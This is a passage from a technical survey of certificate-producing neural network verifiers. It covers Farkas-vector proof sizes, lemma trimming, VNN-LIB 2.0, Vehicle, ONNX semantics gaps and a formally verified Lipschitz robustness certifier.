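$$\text{size}\approx(\text{leaves}+\text{lemmas})\times(\text{multipliers per vector})\times(\text{bytes per multiplier}).$$

Marabou's current encoding has one equation for each neuron's weighted sum and another for each ReLU. A vector has one multiplier per equation. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs and 5 outputs, so its encoding has 605 equations. At 8 bytes per multiplier, a vector takes 4,840 bytes.

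A sparse vector stores only the nonzero multipliers, along with their positions. If a position takes 4 bytes, each stored multiplier needs 12 bytes instead of 8, so this saves space when fewer than two thirds of them are nonzero. The table illustrates the difference for an ACAS Xu network, assuming that 60 of the 605 multipliers are nonzero:

| Contents | Vectors | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
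| Leaves only | 13,000 | 63 MB | 9 MB |
| Leaves and all lemmas | 302,021 | 1.46 GB | 217 MB |
| Leaves and the lemmas left after trimming | 53,145 | 257 MB | 38 MB |

The vector counts are averages from two of Marabou's ACAS Xu experiments, but the sizes are estimates. Preprocessing changes the number of equations, and a text format such as Alethe takes more space. For comparison, an APTP file that lists 14 splits for each of the 13,000 leaves would take about 3 MB.

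The vectors are sparser when the contradiction arises in an early layer, because it needs no equations from later layers. The equation of an inactive neuron also usually has a multiplier of zero. But a contradiction at the output may depend on almost every active neuron, and then a sparse vector saves much less.

### Why the number of leaves can explode

A tree in which every path fixes $k$ ReLUs has $2^k$ leaves. The 13,000 leaves above correspond to about 14 splits per path, so the search left most of the 300 ReLUs unsplit. Splitting every path once more would double the certificate's size.

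Some queries force this growth. The previous example $y=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-\frac12\mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ always outputs 0, but linear bounds prove only $y\le\frac12$ until the verifier splits on the sign of $x$. Suppose a network adds $n$ copies of this function, each with its own input, and a violation means the sum is at least $\frac14$. If a leaf leaves even one copy unsplit, the linear constraints still allow that copy to contribute $\frac12$, so the verifier cannot close the leaf. With ReLU splits alone, every path must therefore split all $n$ copies, and the tree has $2^n$ leaves. For $n=20$, the network has 40 ReLUs and the tree has 1,048,576 leaves.

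Learning clauses would not help, because each contradiction depends on all 20 splits and so rules out only one leaf. A format with more general lemmas would help. A proof could then show separately that each copy outputs at most 0, using two leaves per copy (40 in total), and add the 20 inequalities. Marabou's lemmas cannot express these inequalities because each lemma bounds a single variable. A better format can shorten many certificates, but no format can keep all of them short unless NP = coNP.

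### How exact fractions grow

A checker that calculates exactly also needs memory for long numbers, but the amount is manageable for a Farkas vector. A multiplier in double precision has 53 binary digits, a weight in single precision has 24 and a bound in double precision has 53, so their product has at most 130. Adding hundreds of these products takes some extra digits, especially if the terms differ greatly in size. The numbers do not grow from layer to layer, because the vector leads directly to bounds the checker already has.

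Floating-point numbers have denominators that are powers of two, so their sums do too. Adding other fractions can produce a larger denominator, as in $\frac13+\frac15+\frac17=\frac{71}{105}$.

Denominators can grow quickly in bound propagation, where the upper line around a ReLU has slope $u/(u-l)$. Suppose each layer has 50 undecided ReLUs, and the slopes in the first layer have unrelated 60-bit denominators. The bounds can then have denominators of $50\times60=3{,}000$ bits in the second layer, 150,000 bits in the third, and 7.5 million bits in the fourth. A checker can prevent this growth by replacing each upper line with a slightly higher one that has short coefficients, since any line above the ReLU's graph is valid.

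Solving for exact multipliers can also produce long fractions. If 605 equations have whole-number coefficients of 24 bits, the numerator and denominator of a single multiplier can each have about 17,000 bits, so the fraction would take more than 4 KB instead of 8 bytes. Fractions from real networks should be far shorter because most of the coefficients are zero, but it still makes sense to keep the rounded multipliers whenever the bounds have enough slack to cover the rounding error.

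### Removing lemmas that the proof does not need

Marabou originally stored lemmas as soon as it derived them, although many never contribute to a contradiction. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac and colleagues remove the unused lemmas during the search.

The method traces the bounds behind each leaf's vector, as clause learning does, and marks every lemma it reaches as used. Once Marabou has finished a node and its descendants, it deletes the node's unmarked lemmas.

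In their example, a violation requires $y\le-1$, although the output is a sum of nonnegative terms. Marabou has learned two lemmas, $f_2\le0$ and $b_3\le0$, and the vector at the leaf gives

$$-f_1+b_3-2f_2-4f_3+2y=0.$$

The coefficient of $f_2$ is negative, so the proof uses the lower bound on $f_2$. It does not need the lemma $f_2\le0$, but it does use $b_3\le0$. Since $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$ are at least 0, the left side is at most $-2$.

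The lemma $b_3\le0$ turns out to be unnecessary as well. Without it, the query's own bound $b_3\le1$ still limits the left side to $-1$, which is enough for a contradiction. Isac and colleagues have two procedures for finding such lemmas:

- The local procedure takes one vector at a time and drops the lemmas that tighten the result least, until dropping another would break the proof. This removes as many lemmas as possible from that vector's list.
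- The global procedure first tries to drop lemmas that depend on many others, because those may then become unnecessary too.

Both procedures keep any lemma that another part of the proof already needs. For example, suppose a proof has a margin of 1 and uses two lemmas that contribute 0.5 and 0.6, so it can drop either one but not both. If another leaf needs the first lemma, both procedures keep it and drop the second.

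The published pseudocode allows a procedure to use up the whole margin. That is fine for a lemma, but at a leaf it would leave a maximum of exactly 0, which is not a contradiction. A checker would reject such a leaf, so this could make a valid proof fail but would not let a false one pass.

Isac and colleagues tested the method on six benchmarks. The table shows average results for the global procedure:

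| Benchmark | Vectors before | Vectors after | Checking before (s) | Checking after (s) | Solving before (s) | Solving after (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 | 8.2 | 266.0 | 288.4 |
| CERSYVE | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 | 2.8 | 87.0 | 104.6 |
| CORA | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633.5 | 365.3 | 1,277.9 | 1,405.7 |
| MaxLeaky | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 60.9 | 60.0 |
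| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| SafeNLP | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 14.7 | 15.9 |

(MaxLeaky is the wine classifier mentioned earlier. The solving times include SAT queries.)

Overall, the researchers report 37 to 82 percent fewer vectors and 30 to 88 percent less checking time, while solving time rose by 7 to 20 percent. The exception was MaxLeaky, where solving became slightly faster, possibly because of better data structures. Checking time often fell by a larger percentage than the number of vectors, and the researchers suspect this is because the remaining lemmas have sparser vectors.

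How much time trimming saves depends on the benchmark. On CORA, checking took longer than solving without trimming, and trimming added 128 seconds of solving but saved about 1,270 seconds of checking. On CERSYVE, trimming added about 18 seconds of solving and saved only 11 seconds of checking, so a user who checks each proof once would get a smaller certificate but spend more time overall.

Tracing alone accounts for most of the reduction. On ACAS Xu, it brought the average down to 59,231 vectors. It also raised the number of UNSAT answers within the time and memory limits from 82 to 107, compared with 104 for the local procedure and 96 for the global one. Tracing alone never ran out of memory, while the local procedure did on 11 queries and the global one on 20. Memory remained a problem on SafeNLP, where Marabou, limited to 2 GB, ran out on 272 of 1,080 queries without trimming and on 208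 with the local procedure.

### Proving the property on a smaller network

In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Yizhak Elboher and colleagues instead propose shrinking the network before proving anything about it. Their certificate has two parts. One proves that a smaller, "abstract" network has no violation. The other proves that, for every input in the region, the abstract network allows the original network's output. Together, they prove that the original network has no violation either.

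The abstraction comes from CORA, a verifier that can remove neurons with similar ranges and replace their combined effect with an interval. In the paper's example, three of the five hidden neurons have the ranges $[0,0]$, $[0,0]$ and $[0.09,0.11]$, and feed the output with weights 1, 1 and $-5$. Together they contribute between $-0.55$ and $-0.45$, so CORA deletes them and lets the output neuron's bias take any value in that interval. Marabou can handle this by treating the bias as an extra input.

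A program can check the abstraction without search by confirming that the remaining weights are unchanged, that the ranges of the deleted neurons are correct, and that the interval follows from those ranges and the weights.

A slip in the paper shows why this check is needed. When the paper translates the example for Marabou, it gives the bias the interval $[-0.05,0.45]$ instead of $[-0.55,-0.45]$. At the centre of the input region, the original network outputs 0.2, but the abstract network with the wrong bias allows only outputs from 0.65 to 1.15. A proof about that abstract network would not apply to the original, and the check would reveal the error.

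Any fast verifier, even one that cannot produce proofs, can search for a suitable abstraction. If it finds a violation that the original network does not have, the algorithm makes the abstraction more precise and tries again. The slower proof-producing verifier needs to run only after the fast one has returned UNSAT.

CORA's abstraction and Marabou's proofs both exist, but the researchers leave implementing and testing the combination to future work. They expect smaller certificates, which is plausible because fewer neurons mean shorter vectors. However, the intervals also loosen the bounds, and the certificate could end up larger if the verifier then needs more splits.

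### Where to spend the effort

A verifier can log every reason, trim the log or record only the splits. In their tests of PICID, Isac and colleagues compared these choices on ACAS Xu. The table shows average times for UNSAT queries that all the tools solved:

| Tool | What the proof contains | Solving (s) | Checking (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou with Alethe proofs | Reasons for every step | 522 | 395 |
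| PICID | Reasons, with unused lemmas removed | 226 | 114 |
| PICID on 16 cores | The same, from separate workers | 128 | 288 |
| NeuralSAT | Splits only | 49 | 731 |

NeuralSAT was by far the fastest at solving, but checking its proofs took 15 times as long. PICID on a single core had the lowest total time, 340 seconds. Results can be very different on other networks. On the MNIST_FC image classifiers, checking PICID's proofs took about 3 seconds, compared with 75 for solving. APTPchecker, which checks NeuralSAT's proofs, also did much better on image classifiers in its developers' tests.

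Using 16 cores made PICID solve faster but more than doubled the checking time, so the total rose to 416 seconds. Isac and colleagues suspect that the workers prove similar lemmas separately, and they plan to let workers share them. The checker, Carcara, also ran on only one thread. Checking is easy to divide in principle, because one core can check a lemma while another checks a leaf that relies on it. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* explains that the APTP format lists its leaves as separate cases so that checking can be divided. Parallel checking takes less time but does not reduce the total work or the size of the file.

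For verifiers that already compute Farkas vectors, these results favour storing sparse vectors and tracing the lemmas before writing the file, as PICID does. Recording only the splits makes more sense when a verifier cannot export the justification for each step or would produce too much of this data. For example, a GPU verifier that stored 10,000 single-precision slopes for each of 20,000 branches in a batch would need 800 MB for that batch alone.

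### How far certificates lag behind verifiers

The largest networks with checked certificates in 2025 and 2026 depend on how much detail the certificate contains:

| Checker | Largest network | Contents of the certificate | Certificates checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imandra | 137 ReLUs | Every step, but no lemmas | 276, all valid |
| Carcara, for PICID | 1,024 ReLUs | Every step after preprocessing | 207 valid for 215 UNSAT answers, including some on a network with 512 ReLUs |
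| Marabou's own | 1,750 ReLUs | Every step after preprocessing | 104 in the comparison of trimming methods |
| APTPchecker | 3,920 neurons | Splits only | 363 of 400 queries finished, across 16 networks |

Each query behind the PICID and Marabou figures also covers only part of a robustness check. For both MNIST_FC and CORA, the researchers split each image's robustness query into nine, one for each wrong digit. A user needs all nine proofs to know that no small change to the image can alter the network's answer.

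Verifiers that don't produce certificates now scale to networks with millions of neurons, according to *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*. That is at least several hundred times as many neurons as the largest network in the table has. The benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues list for VNN-COMP 2026 include one built on VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The competition also sets tighter time limits than PICID had. The limits for all the queries in a benchmark can total at most six hours, so 100 queries would get an average of at most 3.6 minutes each. PICID had up to 90 minutes per query on ACAS Xu and MNIST_FC, but it ran on ordinary processors, whereas most competition entrants used a GPU.

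The number of neurons exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a large network can be easy to verify if the input region is small. Suppose a network has a million ReLUs, but all except 50 are always active or always inactive in the region. The search only has to consider those 50. A dense Farkas vector would still have about two million multipliers and take 16 MB, so 1,000 leaves would need 16 GB. A certificate based on bound propagation could store 50 slopes per leaf, or 400 bytes in double precision, and let the checker recompute the rest from the weights. The checker would also have to prove that the other ReLUs never change phase, which takes more computation but not necessarily a larger file.

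## Does the certificate answer the question the user asked?

Not necessarily. A checker confirms that a set of constraints has no solution, but the user asked about a trained network and the things it processes, such as images. Several translations lie between the two, and a mistake in any of them can lead to a valid certificate for the wrong query. The table follows the property "no image within this distance changes class" from the sentence to the certificate:

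| Step | Possible mistake | Existing check |
|---|---|---|
| From the sentence to a formula | The formula measures distance in a way the user did not intend | None, apart from people reading it |
| From pixels to network inputs | Wrong scaling | Vehicle does the conversion if the user states the scaling |
| From the formula to a VNN-LIB file | "And" instead of "or" | Type checking catches some slips, but not this one |
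| From the trained network to an ONNX file | The exporter changes an operation | Test runs |
| From the files to the verifier's constraints | The verifier misreads a file | Test runs, or a checker that reads the files itself |
| Preprocessing | A false bound on a neuron | None in Marabou's proofs |
| From the constraints to UNSAT | A bug in the search | The certificate |

The certificate covers only the last step.

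### From a sentence to a query

The sentence leaves several terms undefined. Nobody can define the set of all images a network will encounter, so specifications usually cover small regions around the images in a dataset, as Cordeiro and colleagues explain. "Distance" could mean the largest change to any one pixel or the total change to all of them. "Changes class" also needs a definition. Cordeiro and colleagues define robustness as a limit $\delta$ on how far the outputs can move, which is a different property from keeping the same class. If two classes have scores of 0.51 and 0.49, lowering the first by 0.02 and raising the second by 0.02 swaps them.

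Suppose the user decides to verify that the correct class $c$ keeps the highest score if every pixel stays within $\varepsilon$ of a reference image. The property is violated if $y_j\ge y_c$ for at least one other class $j$. With ten classes, the query needs an "or" of nine inequalities. If the user writes "and" instead, an input counts as a violation only if all nine wrong classes score at least as high as the correct one. For example, if there are three classes and the correct one scores 1 while the others score 2 and 0, the network has made a mistake, but the faulty query doesn't count it as a violation.

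Scaling is another source of mistakes. For many classifiers, the surrounding software first converts each pixel value $p$, between 0 and 1, into a network input $x=(p-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are fixed. Suppose $\sigma=0.25$ and the user wants to allow pixel changes of up to $2/255$. The query should then allow input changes of up to $8/255$. A user who forgets the scaling and writes $2/255$ allows pixel changes of only $0.5/255$. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of $1/255$, so the reference image is the only such image in the region. The verifier will probably answer UNSAT, and its certificate will be correct, but it will prove only that the network classifies that one image correctly.

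A mistake that makes the query too narrow is hard to notice because the user hopes for UNSAT. A query that is too wide is less dangerous. For example, Cordeiro and colleagues describe encoding "yes" and "no" as 0 and 1 and letting the input take any value from 0 to 1. An UNSAT answer still covers both real cases, and if the verifier reports a violation at a meaningless value such as 0.97, someone can investigate and find that it is a false alarm.

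Two tests catch some of the narrow queries. In the first, the user passes slightly altered images through the deployed software's own scaling and checks that the results lie inside the query's input region. In the second, the user deletes the condition on the outputs and runs the query again. The answer should be SAT, because any input in the region now satisfies the query. If it is UNSAT, either the input constraints contradict each other or the verifier's answer is wrong.

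### Vehicle and the embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call this problem the embedding gap. People state properties in terms of real quantities such as metres or brightness, but a network's inputs and outputs are usually scaled numbers without units. Let $f$ be the network, $e$ the function that prepares its inputs and $u$ the function that interprets its outputs. A proof about the whole system then has three parts:

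1. The network $f$ has some property $\Xi$, stated in terms of its raw inputs and outputs.
2. If a network has property $\Xi$, then its combination with $e$ and $u$ has a property $\Phi$, stated in real units.
3. If the combination has property $\Phi$, the whole system is safe.

A verifier can prove the first part, and a proof assistant is well suited to the third. Neither handles the second part well, because verifiers cannot reason about arbitrary calculations in $e$ and $u$, and writing out $\Xi$ by hand in a proof assistant is impractical for a network with tens of thousands of inputs.

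Vehicle is a specification language that automates the second part. The user writes $\Phi$, $e$ and $u$, and the compiler works out the queries for Marabou. In the earlier example of the car in a crosswind, the requirement is $|y+2s_0-s_1|<1.25$ for sensor readings $s_0$ and $s_1$ between $-3.25$ and $3.25$ metres. The network takes the scaled inputs $x_i=(s_i+4)/8$. Substituting $s_i=8x_i-4$ gives two queries, both with $x_0$ and $x_1$ between 0.09375 and 0.90625. One looks for a violation with

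$$y+16x_0-8x_1\ge 5.25,$$

and the other for one with $y+16x_0-8x_1\le 2.75$. A person could easily make an arithmetic mistake here. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle converts it back to metres.

Vehicle cannot tell whether the car's own software uses the same scaling. Suppose the network computes $y=-16x_0+8x_1+4$. Then $y+16x_0-8x_1$ is always 4, so both queries are UNSAT, and each certificate needs only this one equation. Now an engineer fits a sensor with a wider range and changes the car's scaling to $x_i=(s_i+5)/10$. The same network now outputs $y=-1.6s_0+0.8s_1$, so

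$$y+2s_0-s_1=0.4s_0-0.2s_1.$$

At $s_0=3.25$ and $s_1=-3.25$, this is 1.95, which breaks the requirement. The network file has not changed and both certificates are still valid, but the proof that the car stays on the road no longer applies.

Vehicle protects against changes to the network itself. When it exports a verified property to a proof assistant, it stores a hash of the network file, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. If somebody retrains the network, the proof assistant rejects the old result. If the network hasn't changed, users can reopen the proof without rerunning the verifier. Daggitt and colleagues report in their 2026 paper that this works in Agda and Rocq, but not yet in Isabelle or Imandra.

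Vehicle's developers have proved in Agda that their method of compiling specifications into verifier queries preserves their meaning. But the compiler itself is written in Haskell, so users must still trust that it follows this method. The export to proof assistants has only a written proof, which assumes that several parts of the compiler are correct. Daggitt and colleagues accept that the compiler becomes part of the trusted base, but consider the risk of a mismatch low because the language is small.

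### What VNN-LIB 2.0 adds

The next step is to write the query in VNN-LIB. Version 1.0 of the format never had a formal syntax. Every team had to write its own parser, as Ladner and colleagues explain, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) includes a version 1.0 example in which every line of input bounds lacks a closing bracket. A strict parser would reject the file, and a lenient one could put the missing brackets in the wrong place.

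Version 1.0 also numbered a network's inputs in a single list. If the user numbers a colour image pixel by pixel but the parser lists all the red values first, most of the bounds apply to the wrong inputs. Both lists have the same length, so the mistake may not cause an error message. The format also had no number types and no semantics, which would define the mathematical problem that a file represents. Without that definition, nobody could prove that a parser or checker had interpreted a query correctly.

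VNN-LIB 2.0 has a formal grammar, a type system and a semantics. After a line with the version number, the first query about the car could look like this:

```
(declare-network controller
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.90625))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.09375))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.90625))
(assert (>= (+ Y[0] (* 16.0 X[0]) (* -8.0 X[1])) 5.25))
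```

The declaration gives the type and shape of each input and output. The word `real` lets the verifier treat the network as a function on real numbers, so the file at least shows that the answer may ignore rounding. A type checker would reject `X[2]`, because the two inputs are numbered 0 and 1. It would also reject a network file with the wrong shape or a comparison between two different number types.

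Type checking cannot show that a query is the one the user intended. If the user typed `<=` instead of `>=` in the last line, the query would still be well-formed. If a network takes two images of the same size, the user could also swap them without breaking any rule, because VNN-LIB matches declared inputs to those in the network file by order and doesn't require their names to match.

The semantics defines a query as the yes-or-no question of whether some input to the network makes every assertion true. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole definition in Agda, so others can use it to prove theorems about parsers, verifiers and checkers. They describe it as a crucial step towards verified certificate checkers.

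The new version also allows queries about several networks, for example to compare a network with its retrained successor. Users previously had to merge the networks into one file, so they verified a file they did not deploy.

Adoption of VNN-LIB 2.0 has been quick. In VNN-COMP 2026, every benchmark in the main track had a version in this format. The tools could read most of these files and used version 1.0 when a file contained something they didn't support. The organisers hope to use only version 2.0 next year. A standard format for certificates is still a proposal.

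### What an ONNX file leaves open

The semantics of VNN-LIB 2.0 leaves the meaning of the network to be defined separately. Roy and colleagues define what a network format has to provide, including the mathematical function that each file represents, and call this a network theory. This lets VNN-LIB stay the same when ONNX changes, but somebody still has to write the network theory for ONNX, which has no formal semantics of its own.

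An ONNX file describes a network as a graph of operators, such as matrix multiplication or ReLU. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) counts 193 operators. Most image classifiers use the convolution operator. Cordeiro and colleagues found that the ONNX documentation explained it in a single sentence, which said that it takes an input and a filter and "computes the output". For other operators, the documentation refers readers to software libraries such as NumPy.

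One such detail is how Add combines arrays of different shapes. Suppose a network adds the list $(1,2)$ to a two-by-two table of zeros. NumPy adds the list to each row:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{rather than}\quad\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\2&2\end{pmatrix}.$$

If a verifier's developer assumed the second rule, the verifier would analyse a different network from the one the user runs, and it could write a valid certificate for that network. Comparing the verifier's version of the network with the real one on a few inputs would probably reveal this mistake, but rare cases are harder to test. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025) reports, for example, that ONNX does not define what an operator should do when a result is outside the range of its number type.

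The meaning of an operator can also change. ONNX groups its operators into numbered sets, and *Analysis of Failures and Risks in Deep Learning Model Converters* (2023) reports 18 sets by 2023, with 149 additions and 217 updates in total. Roy and colleagues therefore want verifiers to read the version number from the network file, and users to record it with their results. Programs may also read faulty files without reporting an error. ONNX warns in its security documentation that loading a file does not automatically run the format's checker, and that a file that passes may still contain operators that break the specification.

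Most developers train a network in a framework such as PyTorch and then convert it to ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues describe this conversion as largely manual and unverified. A team can avoid relying on it by deploying the ONNX file itself, so that the verified file is the one that runs.

A working group called SONNX has been writing precise definitions for part of ONNX since 2024, for use in safety-critical systems. It had not announced a release date as of Roy and colleagues' 2026 paper. An offshoot of the project, *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, shows how such definitions can work. Each operator has a description in words, a mathematical definition in the verification tool Why3, and an implementation with a proof that it matches the definition. Why3 then generates C code from the implementation. A checker that used the same definitions would interpret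 each operator the same way as the deployed code, although users would still have to trust the step that generates the C code.

### Which files does the checker read?

Even when the user's files are right, a verifier can misread them. A checker that gets its query from the verifier will repeat the mistake. The existing checkers differ in where they get their information:

| Checker | Source of the network | Source of the region and violation |
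|---|---|---|
| Marabou's own | Marabou's internal data | Marabou's internal data |
| Imandra | A file written by Marabou | The same file |
| TorchLean, for VNN-COMP queries | A file written by a Python program | The same file |
| APTPchecker | The user's ONNX file | The certificate |

TorchLean's Python program reads the ONNX and VNN-LIB files and extracts the weights, region and property for Lean. George and colleagues do not claim to verify this conversion. They aim to make it an explicit step so that users can see where the part checked in Lean begins.

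APTPchecker reads the weights from the original file, so it could catch a verifier that had stored one of them incorrectly. But the certificate states the region and the violation, so somebody still has to compare these with the VNN-LIB file. Otherwise, a verifier could prove a property for a smaller region than the user requested.

Ideally, a checker would read both of the user's files itself. VNN-LIB 2.0 comes with a ready-made parser, which makes this easier and should end the disagreements between parsers. But if the verifier and the checker both use it, a bug in the parser will affect them in the same way.

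### Preprocessing adds unproved premises

Marabou's proofs start only after preprocessing, so they assume the bounds from that stage without proof.

A false bound on a neuron inside the network can remove part of the input region. In an example by Desmartin and colleagues, the inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1, and the first neuron computes $z=2x_1+x_2$. Preprocessing should find that $z$ lies between 0 and 3. If a bug produces an upper limit of 2 instead, the certificate covers only inputs with $2x_1+x_2\le 2$, which leaves out a quarter of the region. Checking the certificate would not reveal a violation at $x_1=x_2=1$, even though the region in the user's file is correct.

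A false bound can even rule out every input. In the toy query from the first section, $b_1=x_1-x_2$ is always at least 1, but the worked example by Isac and colleagues adds the bound $b_1\le 0.5$ for illustration. Suppose a preprocessing bug had produced this bound, and change the violation to $y\le 0.5$. The network always outputs 0, so every input now violates the property. The checker would still accept an UNSAT answer, because the vector $(-1,0,0)$ passes its test. That vector gives $-x_1+x_2+b_1$, which has to be 0 but is at most $-0.5$ under the false bound. Running the query again without the output condition would expose this bug, but not the one that removes only a quarter of the region.

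Marabou's proof format could already justify many of these bounds. The limit $z\le 3$ follows from the equation for $z$ and the bounds on the inputs, so a Farkas vector proves it. One of the permitted ReLU rules then gives the same limit for the neuron's output. Preprocessing could record these steps as lemmas, or the checker could recompute simple interval bounds in one pass through the network. Marabou also merges and renumbers variables, so the certificate would need a list of what happened to each one. SAT solvers already include their simplifications in their proofs, as in the proof for the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem.

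### What exists and what is only planned

In *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, Cordeiro and colleagues list five requirements for a complete approach: a rigorous semantics, a way to bridge the embedding gap, a link to the deployed implementation, certificates, and support for training networks to meet a specification. None of the eight tools they compared met all five. Vehicle met three, Marabou two, and α,β-CROWN none. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* similarly aims to develop programs that combine neural networks with ordinary code and come with proofs of all three parts described above.

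Some of this programme now exists:

| Goal | Built by late 2026 | Still proposed or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Semantics | VNN-LIB 2.0, defined in Agda | A formal semantics for ONNX |
| Embedding gap | Vehicle, with Marabou and four proof assistants | Connections to more verifiers |
| Certificates | Marabou's proofs and the Imandra checker | Checked certificates inside Vehicle, and a standard format |
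| Deployed implementation | Tools for small or quantised networks, and a few verified operators | Verified code for whole networks of practical size |

The more ambitious of Cordeiro and colleagues' two proposals is a single language for training, running and verifying networks, in which a program's types express the properties it must have. The program would then be its own certificate, and the type checker would check it. They concede that the language would have to compete with well-established tools, and that checking such detailed types efficiently is still difficult.

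They consider the other approach more realistic in the short term. Developers would keep their existing tools, but each tool would have a formal description of what it accepts and returns, and supply a certificate with its result. For the image property, Vehicle would calculate the scaled region and pass it to the verifier in a VNN-LIB 2.0 file, and a checker would check the certificate against that same file. No verified checker seems to start from the VNN-LIB file yet, and one that did would also need a formal definition of what the ONNX file computes.

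## Is it better to prove the verifier itself correct?

Proving a complete verifier correct is probably not better at present than checking the proofs it produces. A proof about the whole program would make certificates unnecessary, but it would have to cover far more code than a proof about a checker, and developers would have to update it whenever they changed the search. The approach works better for small programs. Researchers have verified a small program that certifies a classifier's answers in milliseconds, but it is not a complete verifier, and its guarantee does not account for rounding in the network.

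### Two theorems

Both routes can end in a machine-checked theorem, but about different programs:

- For a certifying verifier, the theorem is about the checker: if it accepts a certificate for a query, the query has no violating input.
- For a formally verified verifier, the theorem is about the verifier: if it answers UNSAT, the query has no violating input. Its answers need no certificate.

Neither theorem guarantees useful answers. A checker that rejects everything satisfies the first, and a verifier that always answers "unknown" satisfies the second. Proving a verifier complete would also require proving that it always finishes with the right answer.

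Suppose a script runs a certifying verifier, passes the certificate to a verified checker, and prints UNSAT only if the checker accepts. Its UNSAT answers carry the same guarantee as those of a verifier that has itself been proved correct, so the practical difference between the two approaches is how much code the proof has to cover.

| | Certifying verifier and verified checker | Verified verifier |
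|---|---|---|
| Proof effort | The checker, once | The whole verifier |
| Speed | Every answer costs extra time for writing and checking the certificate | No extra step, but the proved code may be slower |
| Changing the search | Needs no new proof if the certificate format stays the same | Needs a new proof for every change that could affect an answer |
| A bug in the search | The checker rejects the certificate | The proof rules it out |
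| A mistake in the theorem's definitions | A false UNSAT can pass | A false UNSAT can pass |
| What an outside auditor receives | A file to check | The program, its proof, and a claim that this program gave the answer |

The last row matters when the auditor doesn't trust the developer. An auditor with a certificate can run any suitable checker and doesn't need to know which verifier produced it. Without a certificate, the auditor must repeat the whole search to confirm that the verified program gave the reported answer. Certificates are less attractive when a program must answer millions of small questions while a system is running, since nobody would inspect millions of files.

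### A verified robustness certifier

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, took the second route for this kind of small question. Their program takes a classifier's output for some input and decides whether it can guarantee that no input within distance $\varepsilon$ gets a different class. They wrote it in Dafny, a language in which programmers state what each function must do and an automatic prover checks that the code does it.

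The method uses Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. For each pair of classes, the program computes a number $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the difference between their scores by at most $Ld$. It certifies the output if the top class leads every other class by more than $L\varepsilon$. For example, with $L=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, a lead of 2 is enough because it can shrink by at most 1.2.

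To find $L$, the program multiplies together limits on how much each layer can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two values, so the program needs to calculate limits only for the weight matrices. The operator norm of a matrix $M$ is the greatest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The power method, a common way to estimate this norm, approaches it from below. This is unsafe here because too small an $L$ produces false guarantees. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly replaces $M$ with $M^{T}\!M$, which squares the norm each time. After $n$ steps, it takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which is never less than the norm of the resulting matrix, and then takes the $2^n$-th root to undo the squaring. For the two-by-two identity matrix, whose norm is 1, the bound is 1.414 at the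 start, 1.044 after three steps and 1.0001 after twelve.

The Dafny proof covers both the calculation of $L$ and the final comparison. The program calculates with exact fractions, so it introduces no unsafe rounding errors. The proof assumes three standard mathematical facts as axioms, including the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and users must also trust Dafny.

The proof rules out bugs that the team found in an earlier, unverified certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. That program added $10^{-9}$ to a divisor to avoid dividing by zero, which made its estimate of $L$ too low for layers with small weights. The team exploited this by repeatedly halving one layer's weights and doubling the next layer's, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The old certifier then reported that 98.42 percent of 10,000 MNIST test images were correctly classified and robust at a distance of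 1.58. The team found a counterexample within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had certified. A second bug made the certifier accept any output whose scores were all equal, although the slightest change can break a tie. A third allowed rounding to turn a tiny $L$ into 0.

The verified program was almost as precise as the unverified one. On an MNIST classifier with eight hidden layers of 128 neurons, it certified 95.74 percent of the test images at $\varepsilon=0.3$, compared with 95.76 percent for the unverified program. Computing the constants took 17 minutes for this network and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network. After that, each output took about 8 milliseconds.

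The certifier is not a complete verifier. It never searches for a violation, and it may refuse to certify simply because $L$ is too large. The toy query from the first section shows how loose the method can be. The layers' norms are $\sqrt2$, 2 and 1, so $L=2\sqrt2$. The corners of the input region lie about 1.12 from its centre, where the output is 0, so the method proves only that $y$ is at most 3.17. This bound does not rule out a violation with $y$ between 0.25 and 0.5, even though $y$ is always 0. The certifier therefore works best on networks that developers have trained to keep $L$ small. It supports only fully connected ReLU layers without biases.

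### When the proof is about real numbers

The theorem describes a network that computes with real numbers, which Tobler and colleagues list as a limitation. Murray, one of the three, later tested whether the network's rounding errors matter and found that the method's looseness does not absorb them. On all three of the team's image classifiers, he found certified inputs with a differently classified input inside the guaranteed distance, though these distances were tiny, between about $4\times10^{-8}$ and $2\times10^{-6}$. At the usual distances, he found no certified test image whose guarantee another ordinary image could refute.

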